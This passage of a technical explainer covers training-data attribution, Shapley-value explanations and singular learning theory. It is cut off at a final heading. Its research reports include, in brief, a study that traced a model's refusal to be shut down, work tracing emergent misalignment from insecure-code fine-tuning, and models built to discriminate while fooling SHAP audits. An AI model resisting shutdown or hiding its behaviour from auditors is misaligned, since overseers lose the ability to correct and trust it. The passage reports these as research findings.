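If the path of training matters, a researcher can apply the equation for sₜ to every step of the run, which is known as *unrolling*. The researcher takes an example's gradient at a step where it appears in the batch, multiplies it by the matrices of all the later steps, and compares the result with the query's gradient to get the score. This requires neither a convex loss nor a finished training run. Two recent unrolling methods are SOURCE (Juhan Bae and others, 2024) and MAGIC (Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, 2025). Sindlinger and colleagues expected both to match leave-one-out retraining more closely than influence functions do, but did not test them because neither scales well to many queries.

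Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate unrolling is in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* To find an example's true effect, they replayed a training run and left the example out of a single update. This is a narrower test than removing the example from the data entirely, but it eliminates most of the randomness in the comparison.

The largest correctable error came from a mismatch between the formula and the training method. Existing unrolling formulas assume SGD, but developers train almost all modern language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from one step to the next. When Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, the rank correlation with the true effect at the lowest learning rate tested rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion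 parameters. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlation for Llama was only 0.28, even with the AdamW formula. For a small image network at a high learning rate, it was 0.09. The estimates were also worse for examples that appeared early in the run, as expected, because small differences have more steps in which to grow.

So unrolling does not yet reliably predict the results of retraining in ordinary training settings. It also requires a record of the training run, including the order of the batches, which someone with only the finished model doesn't have.

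Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the influence formula and approximate the Hessian better. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work in which K-FAC, the factored approximation behind EK-FAC, had a lower error than ignoring curvature, but also work in which ignoring curvature often did just as well. In their own tests, adding the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC brought no clear improvement. If the decomposition by Bae and colleagues holds for large models, a better approximation would help only a little, because the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps would remain.

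### Is the leave-one-out effect the right target?

Two training runs on the same data produce different networks if they start from different random parameters or process the data in a different order. Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued in 2025 that the leave-one-out effect, the difference between training with and without a document, is highly sensitive to this randomness. A researcher can therefore learn little about the document's effect from one pair of runs. They would have to repeat both runs many times and compare the averages, but even one extra run is usually too expensive for a large language model.

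Redundancy is a problem even without randomness. If two documents state the same fact, the model may learn it from either one, so each has a leave-one-out effect of about zero even though the model learned the fact from them. An influence function doesn't solve this, because it predicts a group's effect by adding up the predictions for its members. (Data Shapley measures an example's contribution to many different subsets of the data, including those without its duplicate.) The linearization error that Bae and colleagues measured also rose sharply when they removed more examples. Inaccurate predictions for groups are a problem for alignment research, where a developer more often suspects a whole category of documents than a single one.

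### Tests on language models

Because retraining a large language model is expensive, most tests have used retrieval instead. A researcher asks the model for a fact and checks whether the highest-scoring passages state it. Influence functions have done badly on these tests, as the results of Laura Ruis, Tyler Chang and their colleagues showed. BM25, the keyword search that beat Chang's method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It also beat TracIn in a 2022 study by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know and tested how well each method found where those facts came from. Kowal and colleagues cite a further finding from Li and colleagues' *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), that a large influence score can go with a negligible change in the model's behaviour.

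Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check whether a model learns a fact from the passages that state it, instead of assuming that it does. Their training data had 5.6 billion tokens, and for the retraining they left out sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or mentioned both names in a given fact. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, this lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The effect on facts was much smaller, with accuracy on the 601 facts that the main training corpus supported falling only from 18.8% to 15.1%. They kept the queries that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong, which left just 52 of these facts, and another 261 from a model trained on Wikipedia.

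Among the ten sentences with the highest influence for these queries, the proportion containing the removed construction reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25, a keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives, probably because matching "himself" is enough. It did worse than influence functions on facts, but the test put it at a disadvantage by ranking sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct statement and an incorrect one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", BM25 could match only on the country. Influence functions also needed this comparison to reliably find reflexives and words like "anymore", and a developer investigating a bad reply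 may not have a matching good one.

Some of the misses may be real influences. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which reflexive goes with "boy", even though it contains no reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. This could mean the model partly bases its answers on how often a name appeared in its training data. However, Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They trained each model with a single random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

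### What the scores are good for

Influence scores can help a developer filter training data without accurately forecasting each document's effect, as long as removing the top-ranked documents changes the behaviour more than removing others would. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tests this for 15 grammatical phenomena in five models with 67 million parameters. The researchers set aside every sentence that directly showed a phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, by a median of 12 percentage points (range 3 to 44). Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest also lowered accuracy less than removing the most influential ones. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon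 lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for sentences selected for another phenomenon.

This is good evidence that the rankings pick out groups of sentences that matter, at least in small models. But as the paper notes, it doesn't show that the scores predict how large the effect of removing those sentences will be.

Kowal and colleagues found similar evidence when fine-tuning on harmful data. Besides removing the most influential examples, they trained models on those examples alone. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an "evil" rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the selected examples produced a rating about ten times higher.

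Kowal and colleagues also filtered real data. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of assistant conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Concept Influence, which traces a trait instead of a single reply, did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. But the best filter was the crudest, which only measures how far an example's internal values point along the trait's direction. Training on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest gave the same instruction score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. This filter uses no gradients and doesn't estimate the effect of retraining. Success at filtering is therefore not evidence that a method's scores accurately predict what retraining would do.

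The choice of method also affects which documents a developer reads. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, internal values, text embeddings and shared words. A low score doesn't show that a document had no effect, because another method could rank it near the top, and a redundant document can score low even though it helped cause the behaviour.

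A high influence score is a good reason to read a document and to include it in a group to remove before retraining or fine-tuning again. It is a much weaker basis for assigning responsibility. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on the scores could lead to unfair compensation for authors, unwarranted blame, or the removal of the wrong data. None of these tests shows that an influence score would be accurate enough to settle a dispute about one document in a large pretraining corpus, and leave-one-out retraining might not settle it either.

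## What does a Shapley value say about a feature or a training example?

When two documents state the same fact, the Shapley value gives credit to both, unlike leave-one-out retraining. Shapley was working on the more general problem of what taking part is worth to each player in a group, given what the whole group and each smaller group could achieve on its own.

### The axioms and the formula

A *game* in this sense is a list of players with a payoff v(S) for every subset S of them, called a *coalition*. The empty coalition has a payoff of zero. Suppose completing a project takes player 1 and at least one of players 2 and 3. The payoff is then 1 for the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for all the others.

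Now the players join one at a time, and the payoff goes to whoever's arrival completes the project. If player 1 arrives first, the next player completes it. Otherwise player 1 does, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore 2/3, while players 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. Leave-one-out would give player 1 the full payoff and the other two nothing.

For n players, the value of player i is

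φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without player i. The second bracket is what player i adds to S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short set of axioms, which textbooks usually present as four:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of the full group.
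- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's value is the sum of their values in the two games.

The proof breaks a game into simpler ones whose payoff is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. In each of these, players outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and members share the payoff equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a sum of multiples of such games, so additivity determines each player's value. The project game is the game for {1, 2} plus the game for {1, 3} minus the game for {1, 2, 3}, which gives player 1 a value of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

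The Shapley value's uniqueness therefore depends largely on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to defend as a principle of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

### From players to input features

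Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the input features used in one prediction as the players. If a model scores a loan applicant, the payoff of the full coalition is the applicant's score, and the payoff of the empty coalition is the average score. The Shapley values divide the difference between these scores among income, age and the other features.

The coalitions in between are harder to evaluate. A model that takes income as an input has no natural output for an applicant whose income is left out, so the analyst has to fill in the missing value. One option is to average the model's output over the incomes in the whole dataset (the *marginal* distribution). Another is to average only over the incomes of people who match the applicant on the features already in the coalition (the *conditional* distribution).

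These options give different answers when features are correlated. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income, and the model ignores the average income in the applicant's neighbourhood. Both features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, and we measure each in standard deviations from its mean. An applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both gets a score of 1, while the average score is 0.

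| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with no features known | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff with only income known | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff with only neighbourhood known | 0 | 0.6 |
| Payoff with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of neighbourhood | 0 | 0.3 |

Someone who knows only that the applicant lives in a richer neighbourhood should expect a higher income, so under conditional averaging the neighbourhood gets credit for a score that doesn't depend on it. Both columns satisfy all four axioms. Shapley's theorem fixes the division once the analyst has specified the game, but it gives no reason to prefer one game to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions.

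Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should ever get credit, and Kumar and colleagues describe both positions. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly find such credit paradoxical, while Philip Adler and colleagues want to measure indirect influence, which can reveal that a model uses one feature as a proxy for another. An auditor looking for redlining, for example, wants to know whether a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it produces roughly the marginal Shapley values.

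Conditional averaging also makes the result depend on which features the analyst counts as players. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which each average zero but equal 1 in this case. Knowing only one leaves the expected prediction at zero, so each gets 1/2. Now suppose the analyst adds a feature C that is an exact copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so this is the project game again, with A as player 1. The value of A rises to 2/3, and B and C share the other 1/3, even though the model's predictions are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking one, two fairness audits of the same function could report different numbers.

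Marginal averaging, by contrast, combines feature values that never occur together, so the result depends on how the model handles impossible inputs, about which it learned little in training. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations make the models look fair.

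A third option is to fill in missing features with a causal model. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting a salary from age, education and seniority. Marginal averaging ignores that a degree helps people reach senior posts. Conditional averaging includes this effect, but it also treats a degree as evidence about age, although giving someone a degree can't make them older. The paper's method simulates an intervention on education, which changes seniority and leaves age alone. The analyst has to know the causal graph beforehand, which is a demanding requirement.

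### Should a feature's value be zero?

Some critics say that Shapley values credit the wrong features even when the analyst has chosen how to fill in missing features. These critics don't all agree on how the credit should be assigned.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. The paper tests a version of the Shapley value that measures importance across a whole dataset. When two features had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended on only one of them, this version still assigned importance to the other.

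*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to giving credit to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, a microphone that picks up only background noise reveals nothing by itself about what a speaker is saying, but a model can subtract its signal from that of a second microphone that picks up both speech and noise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues' rule requires a nonzero importance for the noise microphone, since it adds information once the other signal is known. No method can both follow this rule and deny credit to suppressor variables, so the analyst again has to decide what "important" should mean.

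Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva instead use a logical standard, under which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Suppose an alarm rings if either of two sensors detects smoke, and each sensor detects smoke half the time, independently of the other. Sensor A detects smoke, sensor B does not, and the alarm rings. A's reading alone guarantees the alarm, so B is irrelevant under their definition, yet B has a Shapley value of −1/8, compared with 3/8 for A.

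One can defend the negative value in this example, since the reading from B did make an alarm less likely before anyone looked at A, but other cases are harder to defend. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can get a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets credit for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends an earlier finding, that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, to Boolean functions with any number of variables. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that this happens because Shapley values average over all coalitions, including some that should not count when explaining a prediction. How much these results matter depends on whether one accepts the papers' definition of relevance, but anyone who reads a zero as "this feature played no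 part" is relying on something close to it.

### Can SHAP predict how a model will respond to a change?

A positive SHAP value for income doesn't imply that a higher income would raise the score, though people often read it that way. For example, Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and a person at x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. Because x is the only feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference of 2, yet moving x in either direction lowers the score.

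Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. It covers every method that is *complete*, meaning that its attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and *linear*, meaning that a feature with no interactions gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user relies only on such a method's attributions to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Across all the models in a sufficiently rich class, no such test is guaranteed to be more accurate than random guessing.

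For example, when a model f has only one feature, its SHAP value at x is f(x) minus the average of f. We can leave f unchanged near x and raise or lower it elsewhere to make that difference any number we like. A function that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same SHAP value.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around x and that some of the reference data lies outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and SHAP gives the right answer for linear models.

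This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the functions it depends on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well SHAP and simpler methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

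One can fairly defend SHAP by saying that its values were only meant to divide up the gap between a model's output and a baseline, not to predict the effect of a change, but this defense rules out many of the method's uses. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model again instead, many times if necessary. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the sensitivities of a specified size, with no false alarms.

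### An audit with human analysts

Explanations might still help people make decisions, even if they are a poor guide to the model's behaviour. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, deciding in each whether a case was risky. The cases came from five datasets, including real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of the eight explanations, in random order and without knowing which version they had. The interface was otherwise the same.

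None of the eight versions produced a statistically significant change in accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19. However, the conditional version raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, a version based on counterfactual cases raised them by 55%, and one that replaces missing features with their average raised them by 49%. Other versions had smaller effects, and one had almost none.

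The estimates for accuracy are imprecise, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. For the version with the best result, the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of about 70%. The rise in confidence is clearer, and it is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to help people catch a model's mistakes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard automatic measures of explanation quality did not predict which versions people found clear. Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, although the result does little to promote such explanations.

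### Training examples as players

In Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley, the players are the training examples, and a coalition's payoff is the performance of a model trained on only the examples in that coalition. If two documents state the same fact and either one is enough for the model to learn it, each gets half the credit.

Computing this exactly requires a separate training run for every subset. Three examples have 8 subsets, 20 have over a million, and the number of subsets of 1,000 examples has more than 300 digits. Sampling random orders reduces the work, but each order still requires training on a series of growing datasets, which takes far more computation than influence functions do.

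Jiachen Wang and colleagues avoided retraining with In-Run Data Shapley, which they introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). They define a small game for each step of SGD. The players are the examples in the batch, and a coalition's payoff is how far the loss on a chosen test example would fall if the step used only that coalition's gradients. Let g be a training example's gradient, gₜ the gradient of the test loss, Hₜ its Hessian, G the sum of the gradients in the batch, and η the step size. Approximating the test loss by a quadratic gives a Shapley value for the training example of

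η g·gₜ − (η²/2) gᵀ Hₜ G

The first term is large if the training example and the test example pull the parameters in the same direction. The second corrects for curvature and splits each pair's interaction equally between the two examples. The values can be computed during ordinary training, without sampling coalitions. An example's total for the run is the sum of its values over all the steps.

Data Shapley estimates what an example is worth to the learning algorithm across many possible datasets, whereas the in-run version measures what it contributed to one particular run. A developer investigating one finished model may well prefer the in-run value. But each step's game begins from the parameters that all the earlier data produced, so the method doesn't measure how the run would have gone if the example had been missing from the start. If we keep only the first term, the total is the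 same sum of direct effects that TracIn uses.

The timing of an example also affects its value. If identical copies of a document appear early and late in training, the early copy may reduce the loss so much that the late one can reduce it only a little further. The two copies then get different values, although the original Data Shapley would value them equally. The symmetry axiom holds within each training step but not across the whole run.

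### When Shapley values select the wrong data

Developers would like to choose training data by keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values. Suppose two documents both state a fact worth 3 points of performance, and a third states a different fact worth 1 point. Their Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A developer who can keep only two documents and follows the ranking will keep both copies of the first fact and get 3 points. Either other pair would give 4 points, so choosing at random would be better on average.

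*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, another 2024 paper by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, shows that selecting data by Data Shapley can be no better than selecting it at random if nothing restricts how performance depends on the training set. It also shows that the selection is optimal when performance is a sum of fixed contributions from the examples, or an increasing function of such a sum. Redundant documents break this condition because each one's contribution depends on whether the other is present.

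In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how much information the Shapley value discards. A game with three players has seven payoffs, not counting the empty coalition, but only three Shapley values, so many different games share the same values. In the project game, adding 1 to both the payoff of player 3 alone and the payoff of players 1 and 2 together leaves the values at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the players are training examples, the pair {1, 2} now scores 2 and the pair {1, 3} scores only 1, but examples 2 and 3 still have equal values.

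Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, changing a game's payoffs can change which orders of adding players are best without changing any Shapley value. They score an order by adding up the group's payoff after each player joins. A random search also quickly found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gives the best order, although it gives the worst order when the two games are added together. Li and colleagues blame the additivity axiom and propose methods without it, which did well in their experiments. With three players, these methods still reduce seven payoffs to three numbers, so they also lose information, though it may be different information.

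### Use on language models

Researchers have also applied the Shapley value to prompts, treating words, sentences or other parts as the players. In *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), the payoff of a set of parts is how closely the model's reply to only those parts resembles its reply to the full prompt. The exact calculation for a ten-part prompt needs replies to 1,024 combinations of parts.

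Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which undermines the efficiency axiom. In the Shapley formula, the payoff for part A alone counts in favour of A and against B, and these terms cancel when we add up the values. If the program generates a new reply each time it needs that payoff, the replies can differ, and then the terms no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the reply to each combination of parts and reusing it. The values then add up correctly, but each payoff rests on a single random reply, so another run may give different values. They still consider the Shapley value a reasonable choice because its principles are well established and there is some evidence that the explanations are useful.

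Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked in 2024 which parts of a supplied text led a model to make a particular statement. They used the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every coalition equally but does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. Each coalition is a set of parts of the text, and its payoff is the probability of the statement when the model sees only those parts. Using this probability avoids the randomness of sampling a reply.

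Most of this work aims to explain outputs or choose data, and its connection to alignment is indirect. Naudot and colleagues, for example, are interested in systems that support human decisions. Grosse and colleagues traced a model's refusal to be shut down, and Kowal and colleagues looked for the data behind emergent misalignment, but they used influence functions and related methods instead of Shapley values. Prompt attribution could help a developer find which instruction led an AI agent to misbehave. But with only a few instructions, the developer can delete each one in turn and run the agent again. Shapley values would help mainly if either of two instructions was enough to cause the misbehaviour, because deleting just one would then change nothing.

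## What does singular learning theory prove, and what is measured with it?

Watanabe's theory starts from the flat directions in parameter space that make the classical influence function fail. It describes how a Bayesian learner's posterior develops when many parameter settings give the same predictions. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, and the theory replaces that number with a measure of the volume of parameter space around the best settings.

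### Why counting parameters fails

A statistician choosing between a small model and a larger one can't simply take the one that fits better, since extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. A Bayesian can get a penalty for complexity by computing the probability that each model gives to the data, averaged over all the parameter values in its prior. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the *free energy*, F, and lower is better. For a well-behaved model with d parameters and n data points,

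F ≈ n L(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Here the loss L is the average negative log-probability of the data points, ŵ is the best-fitting parameter setting, and log is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 data points, each parameter adds about 3.5 to the free energy. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between models, is based on this approximation.

Levine derives the penalty from volume. With n data points, the posterior shrinks to a region about 1/√n wide in each direction, which holds a share of the prior proportional to n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that share is (d/2) log n, up to a constant. The argument works only for a *regular* model, in which different parameters give different predictions and the predicted probabilities respond to a small parameter change in any direction (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). A model that violates either condition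 is singular. If changing the parameters in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged, no amount of data will narrow the posterior in that direction, and BIC's penalty is too large.

Neural networks violate both conditions. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, calls such symmetries boring because they don't distinguish one solution from another. Other flat directions do distinguish solutions. For instance, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

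### The learning coefficient

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and we measure how much of the square where both lie between −1 and 1 has a loss within some tolerance of the minimum. In a regular case, the loss might exceed its minimum by x² + y². In a singular case, the excess might be x²y², as it would be for a model that predicts with the product xy when the correct prediction is zero.

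| Tolerance | Area where x² + y² is below it | Area where x²y² is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.032 |

The singular model has about 700 times as much room at the first tolerance and 10,000 times as much at the second. For small tolerances ε, the volume of nearly optimal parameters in any model that meets the theory's conditions follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

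The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient* and m is its *multiplicity*. The first area shrinks 100-fold when the tolerance does, so λ is 1, which is d/2 for two parameters. The second area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is 1/2. The logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2 and explains why the area shrank 7-fold instead of 10-fold.

Algebraic geometers can get these numbers without computing any areas. They change coordinates until the loss is a product of powers of the coordinates, times a factor that is never zero (Kurumadani, 2026, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*). If a coordinate appears in the loss to the power k and in the volume factor of the coordinate change to the power h, its ratio is (h + 1)/k. The smallest ratio is λ, and the number of coordinates that share it is m. The loss x²y² already has the right form, with k = 2 and h = 0 for both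 coordinates, so both ratios are 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x² + y², we can set x = r and y = rt. The loss becomes r²(1 + t²) and the volume factor is r, so λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them for a network is hard. Mathematicians know exact values for *deep linear networks*, which only multiply matrices, and for some networks with one hidden layer. Kurumadani proves an upper bound for a wider class of one-hidden-layer networks. The bound equals the known value when there is one input, but can be too high when there are more.

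### Watanabe's free energy formula

For a singular model, Watanabe proved that

F = n L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where w₀ is an optimal parameter setting. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the classical formula. In a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. With 10,000 data points, the classical penalty for the two-parameter example is 9.2, while Watanabe's formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4, leaving out the remainder.

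The theorem has several assumptions:

- The data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The possible parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the prior is smooth and positive around the best ones.
- The log-probabilities are *real analytic* functions of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it needs separate treatment.
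- Near the best parameters, the log of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities has a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean.
- The number of data points tends to infinity.

Levine's version also assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need this assumption because it uses a more general form of the variance condition.

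The theorem also gives the expected error on new data when a Bayesian averages her predictions over the whole posterior. This error, measured by how far the predicted distribution is from the true one, is about λ/n. With 1,000 data points, it is 0.001 for the regular example and 0.0005 for the singular one. So the theory can explain how a model with very many parameters can still predict well, at least for Bayesian learning.

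### When the simpler solution wins

The formula also holds in a small region around a single solution, with a *local learning coefficient* (LLC) for that solution. This makes it possible to compare two solutions inside one network. Suppose solution A has an LLC of 20 and solution B has an LLC of 30, but B's loss is lower by 0.01. Ignoring the smaller terms, A has the lower free energy as long as

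0.01 n < 10 log n

which holds up to about 9,100 data points. With 1,000, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 10, but its complexity raises it by 69. With 100,000, the fit is worth 1,000 and the complexity costs only 115.

The switch is sudden because the posterior odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 8,000 data points the odds favour A by about 20,000 to 1, and at 10,000 they favour B by about 2,700 to 1. Researchers call such a switch a *phase transition*. Murfet warns that the theorem doesn't guarantee one in a real system, because the terms the calculation ignores could hide it. If the two solutions have the same loss, no switch happens, and the one with the lower LLC gains a growing share of the posterior as data accumulate.

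### Estimating the LLC

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by moving a trained network's parameters around slightly and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They draw the parameters from a *local posterior*, with density proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

where w* is the trained setting. The first term favours parameters with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. Watanabe showed in 2013 that β should be 1/log n. The estimate is then

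LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at w*)

To see why this works, suppose the loss rises by (h/2)u² when the parameters move a distance u in some direction. If γ is small, the sampled values of u have variance 1/(nβh), so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the curvature h. Each curved direction therefore adds 1/2 to the LLC, and completely flat directions add nothing. Murfet's example is a ten-parameter model whose loss rises in only eight directions, so its LLC is 4.

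Using the Hessian to count curved directions fails at the most singular points, though it is simpler than computing the LLC. For example, the Hessian of x²y² at the origin is all zeros, so it shows no curved directions, even though the LLC there is 1/2.

Drawing the samples takes a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from w*, each step changes the parameters by

(ε/2) × [ −nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + random noise with variance ε

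with the gradient computed on a small batch of data. This is SGD with added noise and a pull back towards w*, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The researcher discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. The pull γ needs some care. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples should cover the region around the minimum without reaching neighbouring ones.

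The estimates closely matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet, so these figures are useful only for comparing similar networks.

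### What the LLC shows about training

*Developmental interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Researchers estimate the LLC at many points in a training run and look for sudden changes. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues did this for a toy model of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The model compresses a list of features, most of them zero at any time, into a few numbers and then reconstructs the list. With five features and two dimensions, for example, it can represent the features as the corners of a pentagon. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, the loss fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, as one would expect if training repeatedly replaced a simpler solution with a more accurate one.

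A team led by Jesse Hoogland then trained and studied a language model with about 3 million parameters, using 50,000 training steps on ordinary text. The model had two layers of eight *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Murfet told Filan that training went through four or five stages, most of them invisible in the loss curve. When Filan objected that they were a little visible, Murfet agreed, but said that reading them off the curve without the other evidence would be like reading tea leaves. According to Kurumadani, many of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the model's behaviour and internal computation. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later *induction*, in which it completes a repeated sequence. If "the cat" has already appeared and "the" comes up again,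 the model predicts "cat".

George Wang and others studied the same model with *refined* LLCs. These restrict the measurement to one part of the network, such as a single attention head, or use the loss on one kind of data. By tracking them over training, the researchers showed how the heads came to do different jobs.

These studies show that, at least in very small models, the LLC can detect changes that researchers have confirmed by other means. In the interview, Murfet said it was unclear whether such phases mattered in very large models. In September 2026, Levine still described the validation as preliminary.

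### Susceptibilities

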